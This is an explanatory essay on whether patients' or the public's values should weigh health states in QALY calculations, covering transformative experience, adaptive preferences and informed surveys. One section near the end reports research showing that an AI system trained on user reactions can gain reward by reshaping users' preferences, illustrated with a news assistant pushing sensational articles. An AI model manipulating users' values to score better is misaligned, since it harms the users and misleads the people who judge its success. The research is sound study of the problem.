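If each treatment costs £100,000, both cost £20,000 per QALY under the public's value. Under the patients' value, the cure costs £50,000 per QALY and the extra years cost £12,500. Patients who are waiting for a cure therefore do better under the public's value, and patients whose lives are at risk do better under the patients' value. Helgesson and colleagues found writers on both sides claiming that their preferred values protect the sick. They dismiss both claims because whether a value benefits patients has no bearing on whether it is accurate.

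NICE's change of value set has a similar effect on real treatments, even though both sets come from the public. The old set dates from the early 1990s. NICE's guide to the change, *The EQ-5D-5L*, explains that people in the new study were less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, though part of the difference comes from a more detailed questionnaire and better methods. Researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new values. For cancer medicines, the median cost per QALY fell by 12%. For medicines that did not lengthen life, such as treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, the median QALY gain shrank by 37%, which made each QALY 1.59 times as expensive (1/0.63).

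That last figure is based on only 11 estimates. Most of the medicines had produced very small gains to begin with, so a modest price cut could offset much of the change, and NICE does not expect many patients to lose access. Lamb's association, which represents the companies that sell the medicines, looked at 71 appraisals and thinks some patients could lose access. NICE acknowledges that people with multiple sclerosis and some other disabling conditions may be worse off, but defends the new set as a more accurate measure of what the public wants. Switching from the public's values to patients' values could change the figures more, because those two groups may disagree more than the public of the 1990s and the public of today do.

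### The case for patients' values

Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles, published up to October 2017, that argued for using either patients' values or the public's. They found 16 arguments for patients and 19 for the public. The most common argument for patients is that they are better informed. A healthy person judges an illness from five short phrases, and tends to overlook both how patients adapt and the parts of life that illness doesn't affect.

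Healthy people may also see severe conditions as more alike than they are. Peter Ubel and colleagues give the example of paralysis on one side of the body, with or without the loss of speech. Both look terrible to a healthy person, so the difference seems small, but being able to talk matters a great deal to someone who lives with the paralysis. If the agency used the public's values, it could therefore judge a therapy that restored speech to be almost worthless.

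Defenders of the public's values reply that patients have the same difficulty at the other end of the scale, because full health is hard to picture after a long illness. Patients' values may bunch near the top, which makes it hard to tell a good treatment from a slightly better one. Some patients may also need to believe that their lives are going better than they are.

Another reply depends on what a state of health includes. If it includes what a person can do, as well as how life feels to her, then she can lose something without missing it. A healthy observer might notice that a wheelchair user has lost the chance to take certain jobs, even if the wheelchair user no longer thinks about them. Someone who thinks health is only how life feels to the patient has no outside standard for calling her valuation mistaken.

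Helgesson and colleagues conclude, with reservations, that experience is the most accurate source overall. They acknowledge a possible bias, since one of the four, Kristina Burström, also led the work on the Swedish experience-based values. They say the balance would shift only if evidence showed that patients are no better informed about their own health than people who read a description of it. This test favours patients, because they could know their illness far better than anyone else and still answer a time trade-off poorly if they misjudge the healthy life they are comparing it with. The conclusion is stronger for questions that ask only about the illness, such as how much pain someone was in yesterday.

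### The case for the public's values

The usual defence of the public's values is that taxpayers fund the health service and should have a say in how it spends their money. Helgesson and colleagues answer that this confuses the question of how bad an illness is with the question of who should decide what to do about it. Voters might be entitled to decide how much to spend on relieving back pain without being the best judges of what back pain is like.

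The surveys ask each respondent to imagine being ill herself, not to act as a taxpayer, and researchers then average the answers. For this reason, John Brazier and colleagues argued in 2005 that calling the results "social values" is misleading. To learn how taxpayers would share out a budget, a researcher would have to describe several groups of patients and ask whom to treat first. Patients pay taxes too, so the taxpayer argument gives no reason to leave them out.

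Still, measuring can be cleanly separated from deciding only if how bad an illness is doesn't depend on whose preferences one consults. Many economists think the value of a health state is simply the strength of people's preferences about it. On that view, no neutral measurement can come first, and choosing whose preferences to use is already part of the political decision. Helgesson and colleagues leave open whether this view is right, but their charge of irrelevance is much weaker for readers who accept it.

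A related argument treats a public health service as insurance. People buy insurance before they know whether they will need it, so the values they hold in advance are the ones that should count. The American panel that recommended using the public's values in 1996 put this in terms of a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules for society without knowing what their own position in it will be.

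The veil may support patients' values instead. Imagine a society of 100 people, one of whom has a serious illness. Someone who could turn out to be any of them would judge a policy by

0.99 × (value of a healthy life) + 0.01 × (value of a life with the illness).

A person behind the veil uses the weights of 0.99 and 0.01 because she doesn't know her own position. She still doesn't know how good life with the illness is, and the obvious person to ask is someone who has it. Helgesson and colleagues cite a 2010 article by Gandjour that reaches this conclusion from economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil. Real respondents are not behind a veil anyway. They usually know they are healthy, and a 30-year-old knows she is unlikely to need a hip replacement soon.

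One version of the insurance argument still holds despite this reply. People buy insurance partly for peace of mind. If a service gave little weight to preventing blindness because blind people cope better than expected, it would not give its members the protection they want. Whether a public service should pay to relieve fears it has reason to think are exaggerated is a political question that better measurement won't answer.

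The last major argument is that patients have a vested interest and could make their illness sound worse so that treatments for it look more valuable. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients often give higher values than the public does, which works against their own interest. In the example above, the patients' value of 0.8 reduced the gain from a cure from 5 QALYs to 2, but it raised the gain from ten extra years of life from 5 to 8. A self-interested patient would therefore give high values for treatments that prolong life. The reply is also weaker for mental illness, where patients may give lower values than the public. Probably few patients know enough about QALYs to work out which answer would help them, though a patients' organization or a drug company could tell them.

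### Do ill people know more, or do they want different things?

The argument from better information depends on the assumption that the public would agree with patients if it knew what they know. If so, asking a depressed person about depression is just a way to get a better-informed answer. If the two groups would still disagree, a value set built from ill people's answers puts their preferences ahead of everyone else's, and its defenders have to justify that.

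Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, devised a way to tell these possibilities apart. Living with depression should teach people about depression, but not about pain. So if depressed people differed from others only in what they know, the two groups should value pain alike. If they value it differently, they probably have different preferences.

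Elliott and Tsuchiya tested this on an existing online survey, in which members of the British public chose between pairs of lives that differed in health and length, from six months to ten years. Of the 767 usable respondents, 59 reported severe or extreme anxiety or depression. The researchers compared them with 130 respondents who did not, matched for age, sex, marriage and education. They also compared 53 people in severe or extreme pain with 96 similar people who weren't.

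| | Respondents with serious anxiety or depression | Matched respondents without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost to slight pain | 0.389 | 0.001 |
| Value lost to moderate pain | 0.319 | 0.028 |
| Value lost to severe pain | 0.561 | 0.218 |
| Value lost to extreme pain | 0.640 | 0.384 |

People with serious anxiety or depression cared much more about avoiding pain, at every level, than other people did. But their valuations of anxiety and depression did not differ reliably from other people's. We would expect the reverse if experience mainly supplied information.

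Fifteen of the 59 depressed people also reported severe or extreme pain, compared with seven of the 130, and the matching did not correct for this. Their greater experience of pain may explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the 53 people in serious pain did not differ reliably from their own comparison group in how they valued pain.

A bigger problem is that only two of Elliott and Tsuchiya's forty comparisons, those for slight and severe pain, passed the conventional 5% test, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. Taking respondents' own health into account also did not improve the overall fit of the model. But the gap has the same direction at all four levels of pain, and it also appears in the larger sample without matching. Elliott and Tsuchiya think it is more likely a real signal than noise, but they urge caution. A study that deliberately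 recruited more people with serious illness could settle the question.

If the finding holds up, it weakens the claim that patients' values are just the public's values with the mistakes removed, but it does not show that the public's values are better. A representative sample of the public consists mostly of reasonably healthy people, so their preferences dominate it.

### What members of the public thought was fair

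The taxpayers' argument assumes that taxpayers want their own guesses about illness to guide spending. In *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public about this in six focus groups of five people, held in Sheffield between 2018 and 2020. Participants first imagined living for ten years in each of two health states. The first involved moderate problems with walking, washing and usual activities. The second involved moderate problems with usual activities, moderate pain, and moderate anxiety or depression.

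The researchers then showed them how patients and other members of the public had answered the same questions. The public had expected the physical problems to harm people's lives more than patients reported, and the mental problems to harm them less.

Most participants had found the states hard to imagine, especially the mental one. One group couldn't agree whether "moderately anxious" meant very anxious or not very anxious at all. Participants were surprised that the health service relies on hypothetical answers, and one compared it to asking people who have never driven a Porsche how it handles. They generally thought patients' answers were more accurate, but that patients might exaggerate or play down their problems. Some doubted that a person with psychosis could report reliably on her own life. Some still wanted the public to have a say.

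Many participants wanted to combine the answers. One proposed giving the public half the weight, patients a quarter, and carers and relatives the other quarter. Such an average may be a reasonable political settlement, but it is hard to say what it measures. If the public says 0.5 because it has misunderstood the illness, averaging its answer with the patients' 0.8 keeps part of the mistake.

The participants were 30 people in one city, and they discussed fairness just after a presentation on how much the public's expectations had differed from patients' experience. A presentation on how patients forget what full health is like might have led them to a different view. Even so, the result is a problem for the argument from taxpayers' rights. If taxpayers' wishes should help decide which method is used, and many taxpayers would prefer the health service to consult patients, then the argument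 counts against the surveys it is supposed to justify.

### Informed public values

Participants in the focus groups also liked the idea of informing the public better before asking it, as long as nobody pushed respondents towards an answer. This is the main compromise in the debate. Researchers would tell a representative sample of the public what patients report about living with the illness, and only then ask the sample for its values. The American panel of 1996, whose recommendation defenders of the public's values often cite, proposed something similar. It wanted values from "a representative sample of fully informed members of the community", a condition that ordinary surveys with five short phrases don't meet.

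Suppose the public in the earlier example reads about patients' lives and raises its rating of the condition from 0.5 to 0.65. A ten-year cure would then gain 3.5 QALYs, and ten extra years with the condition would be worth 6.5. The public and the patients would still be 0.15 apart. If the remaining gap reflected different preferences, a supporter of public values could reasonably accept it, because the respondents would have understood the illness and disagreed with the patients about how much it matters. But the gap might also reflect remaining ignorance. Helgesson and colleagues expect that people would still focus too much on the illness even with more information about it.

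Researchers also have to choose what information to give respondents. A respondent who learns that dialysis patients are in nearly as good a mood as healthy people will probably raise her value for dialysis, while one who learns that many dialysis patients would give up years of life to no longer need it will probably lower hers. Evidence supports both statements, so a fair briefing would include both, and the researchers would have to decide how much space to give each. Some methods of informing respondents work better than others, but all of them require this choice.

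### Who has the relevant experience of AI?

In health research, a diagnosis usually identifies the people with the relevant experience, but AI has no equivalent marker. One person may talk to a chatbot every day, another may work in an office that has replaced half of its staff with software, and a third may apply for a job at a company whose software rejects her without her knowing. The rejected applicant has experienced an effect of AI that she cannot report.

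Early users of an AI system are the easiest people to find, but they are unlikely to be representative. They chose to use it, and many people who disliked it will have stopped, so a survey of current users would be like a survey of patients that left out everyone who had coped badly. Early users probably know more about the system than others, but they may also want different things, such as convenience over privacy. Researchers could adapt Elliott and Tsuchiya's test by asking users and non-users to value something that using the system teaches them nothing about, such as a longer holiday. If the groups differed on that too, users' better information probably wouldn't explain all of their disagreement about AI.

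Workers who have lost their jobs to AI did not choose the experience, which removes one source of bias. But workers in the first occupations affected may differ in pay, age and prospects from those affected later. People who quickly found a better job may no longer think of themselves as displaced, and recruiting through unemployment offices would miss them. Former colostomy patients remember a worse life than current patients describe, and people who have left unemployment might likewise disagree with those still in it. Displaced workers can also say much more about losing a job than about what customers gain from cheaper services.

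The reply to the worry about vested interests may also fail for AI outcomes. Patients often give answers that make a cure for their condition look less valuable, which goes against their own interests. But a displaced worker who says that losing her job was devastating strengthens her case for compensation, and she can see that without understanding QALYs. Early users also have an interest in keeping a product they like. These interests don't make their reports false, but researchers could not cite answers that go against self-interest as a sign of honesty.

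Researchers could instead ask a large sample of the general population to value their own current situation, as the Swedish surveys did for health. The sample would include heavy users, people who gave up and people who never started, so researchers would not have to decide in advance whose experience counts. But it would include few people who had suffered the worst effects, just as the Swedish samples included few people in very poor health. A government planning a retraining scheme would therefore need to seek out displaced workers separately, including those who have since found other work.

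## What if living through an outcome changes what a person values?

Someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, may avoid it. If she tries it and likes it, she has learned something about durian, but she still wants food that tastes good, as she always did. A man who adopts a child may change more deeply. He used to value evenings with friends above almost everything else, but a year after the adoption he would rather spend them with his daughter. He has learned what being a father is like, and what he values has also changed.

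In both cases, a survey would record only a changed answer. The durian eater's second answer corrects her first, so a researcher should use the second. The father's second answer doesn't correct his first in the same way, because a childless man who loves his evenings out need not be mistaken about anything. Elliott and Tsuchiya tentatively found that ill people may want different things as well as know more, which suggests that health values could have the same problem.

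### Judges who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, he argued, that one is more desirable. He used this test to rank the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. If a fool disagrees with Socrates about this, Mill wrote, it is because the fool knows only one side of the question.

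Asking blind people about blindness follows similar reasoning, but Mill's test is stricter because it requires experience of both conditions. People who have been blind from birth and people who have always been sighted know only one, so the competent judges would be people who have lost or gained their sight.

Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed intellectual pleasures later give them up for easier ones. He replied that these people have lost the capacity for intellectual pleasures through neglect, so their preference doesn't count. He therefore disqualifies judges whom experience has changed for the worse, and he needs another standard to define "worse". An opponent could equally claim that scholars have lost the capacity for simple pleasures.

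Later philosophers replaced Mill's panel with one imaginary judge, the person herself with better information. On a *full-information account*, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she fully understood and could vividly imagine the ways her life might go. In Peter Railton's well-known 1986 version, a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

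Everyday cases make the idea attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines a thirsty person who stops wanting a drink on learning that it contains poison. He adds that he would be less keen to leave philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In both cases, as with the durian, information changes a desire by showing that the object isn't what the person thought, and neither case shows what to do about the father.

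James Griffin's book *Well-Being* (1986) also relies on informed desires, but gives them a smaller role. Shemmer explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) that Griffin thinks it is reasonable to desire only what is valuable, so desires depend on the good and not the other way round. Someone who agrees with Griffin can ask whether the father is responding to something valuable in family life, but someone who thinks informed desire creates value can't, and has to decide which of the father's desires to use.

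### Could one person compare very different lives?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. How good a life is for someone depends partly on what it is like to live it, and descriptions may not convey this, so the informed judge would have to experience each possible life. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's article, distinguishes two ways the judge might do this.

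A judge could compare possible lives by living them one after another and remembering them all, but her memories would alter the later lives. A judge who remembers forty marriages can't find out what it is like to fall in love for the first time. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would remember judging her lives from many different points of view, and would need some way to choose between those judgements. Accounts that imagine such a judge remove limitations that, according to Sobel (quoted in Murphy 1999), help to shape our ability to value things at all.

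Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines choices that would make us different people, such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, identifies two objections. The first is that a person's informed self may be too different from her to speak for her. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may have too little empathy to understand what this does to them. Her informed self would need that empathy, and might then want her to be kinder. But the actual person may not care what this stranger wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose.

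Rosati's second objection is that no such judge could exist. Anyone can compare two flavours of ice cream, because tasting them doesn't change the person. But only a sympathetic person can fully appreciate a life of sympathy, and only an insensitive person can fully appreciate a life of not noticing other people's feelings. A judge who could become either would have no settled personality on which to base a preference between the two lives.

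Norlin replies that these objections work only against *full* information. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept this. Stephen Campbell rejects the demand for perfect comparisons, according to *Against utilitarianism*. He proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa doubts that a judge needs to know what a life feels like from the inside, and thinks knowing the facts about it could be enough.

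Beaulieu (1997) answers the objection about empathy by suggesting that a person's ideals count among her present motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, advice from a kinder version of herself appeals to something she already cares about. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the objection's premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it.

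These replies are enough to justify the ordinary practice of informing people before asking them, since health surveys don't need a judge who has lived every life. But they don't help when two reasonably informed versions of the same person want different things. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. This is plausible for some choices between careers, though it gives no guidance to someone who has to choose.

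### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem widely known with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, although Villiger points out in an overview of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience*, that Sobel, Rosati and, much earlier, Henry Sidgwick had raised related issues. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Paul describes Dracula offering the reader a single chance to become a vampire. Dracula's minions praise the life, and a friend who is already a vampire is sure that the reader will be happy too, but adds that one has to become a vampire to understand the value of being one.

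Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes her core preferences or sense of who she is. A *transformative experience* is both. Tasting a new food is normally only epistemically transformative, while having a first child, Paul's main real-life example, can be both.

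Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. People often make big decisions by imagining what each possible life would be like for them and choosing the better one.
2. To do this rationally, they need to know how much they would value each life.
3. If a life involves a new kind of experience, they can't know what it would be like, so they can't assign it a value in this way.
4. The experience may also change their preferences, so even if they could assign values, it isn't clear whether to use their present preferences or their later ones.

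The argument affects surveys that ask people to picture an unfamiliar condition and say how bad it would be. It doesn't affect economists who treat utility as only a summary of a person's choices, because they don't claim that people consult their utilities before choosing. It also doesn't rule out rationally choosing to have a child, since someone can decide for reasons unrelated to what parenthood feels like, such as wanting an heir.

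Some philosophers reject the third step. Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives someone evidence about parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Paul's reply that a person who has learned enough this way has already had the transformative part of the experience. This reply protects Paul's argument but limits it to people who have had no similar experience. The argument probably applies best to gaining or losing a sense.

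Others reply that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It would be reasonable to look. Their paper *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences in advance. Rachel McKinnon adds that avoiding a bad enough alternative may justify choosing an unfamiliar experience. For example, a severely depressed trans person can have good reason to transition without knowing exactly what life will be like afterwards.

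### How far can other people's testimony help?

The box example depends on testimony, which is also what a health service gets when it surveys patients. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, shows how testimony can enter an ordinary calculation. Suppose that 70% of parents in a large random sample value parenthood highly and 30% do not. A person with no other evidence could then be 70% confident that he would value it highly. If high value means 10 and low value means −10 (invented figures), the expected value is

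0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

He treats how much he would value being a parent as an unknown fact, like tomorrow's weather. He can estimate it from the available evidence without having to imagine parenthood.

Paul objects that a decision made this way isn't authentic, because it rests on other people's values instead of the person's own. Pettigrew answers that the person is using other people to learn about himself. If the person discovered that the parents in the survey disagreed with him about everything else, he would stop relying on them, whereas someone who was merely obeying the majority would continue to follow them.

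Pettigrew's reply is convincing, but it leaves a practical difficulty that Sarah Moss has identified. Suppose that 50% of people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one should not use the 50% figure. If she doesn't know whether she will have one, or whether she differs from other people in some other relevant way, she doesn't know which figure applies to her. Large surveys can reduce this problem only if researchers know which differences between people matter.

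Testimony about an experience is less useful when the experience changes what the witnesses value. Paul asks whether Dracula's bite might have twisted the vampires' desires, so that they would praise a life their former selves had good reason to avoid. Even if the vampires were honest, their reports would be poor evidence that a human should want to become one, though good evidence that a new vampire will be satisfied. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that testimony can't tell a person what it will be like to be herself afterwards.

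The problem also affects a common standard in law and policy, which is whether people are better off by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard gives no single answer for some transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever option they took. For example, a person might be content whether she became a parent or remained childless, so she would endorse either decision if asked afterwards.

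Paul suggests giving weight to discovery itself. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes her as saying that even choices that bring hardship reveal what it is like to live with their consequences. So a person could choose parenthood to find out who she would become. This reason may suit an individual who wants a new life, but it would be a strange one for a government to impose a lasting change on people who did not ask for it.

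### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew accepts that a person's values may change and asks how to combine them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company, whose current self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of past, present and future selves. The current self uses her own beliefs about what will happen, but takes an average of all the selves' values. If uᵢ is how much the self at time i values an outcome, and wᵢ is that self's weight, then

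U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with weights that add up to 1.

Suppose that the man in the earlier example values life as a father at −10 before he adopts and at +20 afterwards, while remaining childless would be worth 0 to him throughout (invented figures). With equal weights on his present and later selves, adoption is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 20 = +5,

so he should adopt. If his present self has a weight of 0.8 and his later self 0.2, it is worth

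0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = −4,

and he should not. The answer changes when the weight on his present self passes two-thirds. He may also be unsure whether he will change at all. If there is a 30% chance that he keeps his present values and goes on rating fatherhood at −10, then with equal weights the expected value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.5, only just better than remaining childless.

The formula doesn't specify the weights. Pettigrew suggests they may depend on how far two selves share memories and beliefs, how similar their values are, and whether one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. Giving more weight to similar selves lets a left-wing voter vote without deferring to the conservative she might become. But it also lets a childless man dismiss his future self as a father simply because that self would have different values, and Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong there.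 Asking which values the man *wants* to have doesn't help much, since that may change too. He now wants to be someone who puts friends first, but as a father he would want to be someone who puts family first.

The method also works only if both selves use the same scale. If the father uses large numbers twice as freely as he did before, his 20 equals only 10 on his old scale, and the equal-weight result drops from 5 to 0. The same problem arises when comparing a patient's ratings with a healthy person's, since they may not mean the same thing by "very pleasant", but here both ratings come from the same man. Paul also objects that the method treats a future self as a third party, when the point of the decision is that the father will *be* that person.

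The result can also depend on how detailed the description is. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If adoption is described only as "becoming Sophie's parent", all his selves value it at 2 and not adopting at 1. He then describes the outcomes separately for an introverted Sophie and an extroverted one. As he gets to know her, he will come to value whichever kind of child he thinks he has, but later evidence may show that he was wrong about her. If his selves are weighted equally, adoption is now worth 0, and the recommendation reverses. He proposes describing outcomes in such detail that adding more would not change how any past, present or future self values them, which a questionnaire with five short phrases can't do.

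In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it had she never led it. Only the father's +20 would then count, not the childless man's −10. This avoids having to choose weights, but it seems to rate too highly any change that makes people easy to please.

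### Does being glad afterwards show that a change was good?

People often justify a decision by saying that they will be glad they made it. Pettigrew argues that this reasoning is mistaken unless one adds further premises. One of his examples is Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. Whichever she chooses, she will love the child she has and be glad of her choice, because the other choice would have produced a different child. Her later gladness therefore supports both choices equally, and her present preference for a child without the risk should decide.

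Judging options by whether people are glad of them can even favor the worse one. In another example, a restaurant offers two menus, each with a pill that changes the diner's tastes before dessert. The numbers below are invented to fit this example.

| | Value of lemon sorbet | Value of chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Menu with pill A** | 8 | 9 | Lemon sorbet |
| **Menu with pill B** | −9 | −8 | Chocolate ice cream |

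Suppose a diner must choose between two menus, each with a pill that changes her tastes. If she takes pill A, she will be served sorbet and love it, but wish she had been served ice cream. If she takes pill B, she will be served ice cream and hate it, but be glad it wasn't sorbet. The first menu is obviously better, even though only the second leaves her glad about which dessert she got. Pettigrew argues that she should compare the value of each dessert to the person who would eat it, which is 8 for the sorbet and −8 for the ice cream. Judging both desserts by one set of tastes gives the wrong answer, because she prefers ice cream to sorbet after taking either pill.

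When a survey finds that most people are glad about a change, researchers still need to know how satisfied similar people are without it, and whether they are glad to be without it, before concluding that the change was good. This matters for public policy because support for a policy often rises after it begins. That approval is good evidence for the policy if people's standards have stayed the same, as they did with the durian, but if the policy changed their standards, it produced some of the approval itself.

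### Preferences that shrink to fit

Approval of an outcome is most suspect when people have come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster calls such desires *adaptive preferences*. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objects to the process that forms these preferences, which works without the person noticing. He distinguishes it from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

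Elster distinguishes learning from resignation by asking whether the preference would reverse if the person's circumstances did. Someone who moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city may have learned what it offers. If she still prefers it after moving back, she probably has, but if she prefers wherever she lives, she has only got used to it. Former colostomy patients judged life with a colostomy more harshly than current patients did, which might be such a reversal, though they may also have been unhappier with a colostomy than current patients are.

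The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to measuring well-being by satisfaction or desire. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they see no chance of getting. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. Their society gave widows very little, and they apparently expected very little for themselves. A government that used these answers to allocate medical care would have favored the widowers.

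Officials who apply this objection carelessly could ignore anyone who is content with a life the officials would dislike, which is a particular worry for disabled people. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that society readily offers disabled people the role of "brave inspiration" but not that of someone thriving in an unusual body. Observers unfamiliar with the second role may assume that a contented disabled person must be resigned. Non-disabled people's preferences also adapt to their bodies, but nobody treats their contentment as a sign of resignation.

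In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that many are rational and that the test is whether the person endorses them on reflection. For example, it would be pointless for a man of fifty to keep longing to be a professional footballer. The test is less reassuring for Sen's widows, because a lifetime of low expectations may also shape what a person endorses on reflection.

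It helps to ask what adaptation has changed. People may have developed new skills and activities, which some writers quoted by Helgesson and colleagues call "laudable adaptation". They may instead have become more stoical, so that their happiness depends only on what they think they can achieve.

Suppose two women lose the use of their legs and, five years later, both rate their lives at 8 out of 10. The first has learned to travel alone in a wheelchair, found a new job and joined a basketball team. The second used to go out every evening, but the buildings in her town have no ramps, and she has stopped expecting to leave her flat. The first woman's rating partly reflects what she can now do, while the second woman is judging a more restricted life by a lower standard. A value set built from their answers would treat the two cases as equal and make ramps look almost worthless to the second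 woman.

Researchers could tell the two women apart by asking what each does in a week and what she would do if the town installed ramps. Elster's reversal test is less reliable here. If the first woman regained the use of her legs, she might give up wheelchair basketball at once, but that wouldn't show that she had only pretended to enjoy it. Lowering one's expectations isn't always a mistake, either. If nothing could restore the second woman's access to the town, accepting the loss might be best for her, but her acceptance is troubling because someone could have built the ramps.

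### When an AI system shapes the preferences that judge it

In the cases so far, nobody set out to make the person approve of the outcome. An AI system that learns from its users' reactions could affect what they want and then get credit for satisfying those wants. Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

Engineers commonly model an AI system's decisions with a *reward function*, which scores each event. In the standard model, these scores never change. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), where the system's action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Here θ stands for what the person values at the time, which the system's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same event differently before and after her values change.

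In an invented example, a news assistant chooses one kind of article for a reader each day. One day of sensational articles is enough to change her tastes permanently.

| Daily score | By her original preferences | By her changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Serious articles | 6 | 1 |
| Sensational articles | −4 | 9 |

Over ten days, serious articles score 10 × 6 = 60. Sensational articles score −4 on the first day and 9 on each of the other nine, for a total of 77, so an assistant that maximizes the sum of her ratings at the time will choose them. If the assistant instead judges all ten days by her final preferences, sensational articles score 90, which makes influencing her look even better, but by her original preferences they score −40, which rules it out.

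Using the original preferences would also rule out changes that most people would welcome. If the reader finds poetry dull but would come to love it after a few weeks, an assistant that followed her original preferences would never suggest it. Requiring suggestions to satisfy both her original and her changed preferences would block the poetry along with the sensational articles.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural ways of defining what an AI system should aim for. They find that each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing techniques for aligning AI systems with people's preferences may systematically reward questionable influence. This result is about incentives, so we can't infer from it how much any particular system has changed its users.

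Pettigrew's weights don't solve the problem either. With equal weights on the reader's original and changed selves, sensational articles score (−4 + 9)/2 = 2.5 a day, less than the 6 for serious ones, so the assistant should leave her tastes alone. But if it could make her so enthusiastic that she rated sensational articles at 20, their score would rise to (−4 + 20)/2 = 8. Unlike a person deciding whether to adopt, who has to predict what his future self will value, the assistant can choose what the reader will value, and it would have a reason to make her as easy to please as possible.

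A company that surveyed its users after a year could therefore mistake its system's influence on their values for success. It would learn more by recording what people valued before they started, randomly assigning some of them to wait, and later comparing the two groups. This would show whether the system had changed people's preferences, though not whether the change was good. For example, two people might come to prefer an evening with a chatbot to an evening with friends, one because the chatbot has helped her talk about things she could never discuss before, and the other because she no longer expects her friends to call.

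## Can people be helped to imagine an outcome more accurately?

Before asking a healthy person to value life with arthritis, a researcher could play her recordings of patients, ask how she got over past misfortunes, or let her discuss the question with other people. Researchers have tried all of these methods in the hope of improving answers, which can happen in three ways. An answer can become more stable, so that she gives the same one next month or when the question is worded differently. It can become better informed, so that it is based on true beliefs about the outcome. Or it can move closer to what people say once they live with the outcome.

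A stable answer isn't necessarily based on an accurate picture of the outcome, and people with an accurate picture may still disagree with those who have experienced it. Someone who is convinced that blind people can't cook will give a stable answer based on that mistake. Someone who has learned exactly how blind people live may still rate life with blindness lower than blind people do, because she cares more about seeing.

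Most studies have measured only whether people's answers move closer to those of patients. Brazier and colleagues describe a review of 14 attempts, all published by 2009, to inform the public about states of health. They remark that it is hard to tell whether respondents ended up better informed, because the only sign of it was that their values were closer to patients' values. This is weak evidence, since respondents might also raise their values to please an interviewer who has just played them recordings of cheerful patients.

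### Checking beliefs separately from values

Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, devised a more direct test. They assume that people care about health because of its effects on the rest of their lives. If h is a state of health and t is how long it lasts, its utility is

U = f(c₁(h, t), …, cⱼ(h, t)),

where each c is the amount of one consequence, such as independence, and f combines the consequences according to how much the person cares about each. People can be mistaken about how much independence a condition leaves. How much independence matters to them is a value judgement.

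In the study, 62 members of the public read descriptions of six health states. For each state, they estimated how far they could do what they wanted, enjoy life, be independent, have satisfying relationships and avoid being a burden. The researchers ranked the six states on each of these consequences and compared the rankings with estimates from a survey of 8,022 people in six countries, most of whom had an illness.

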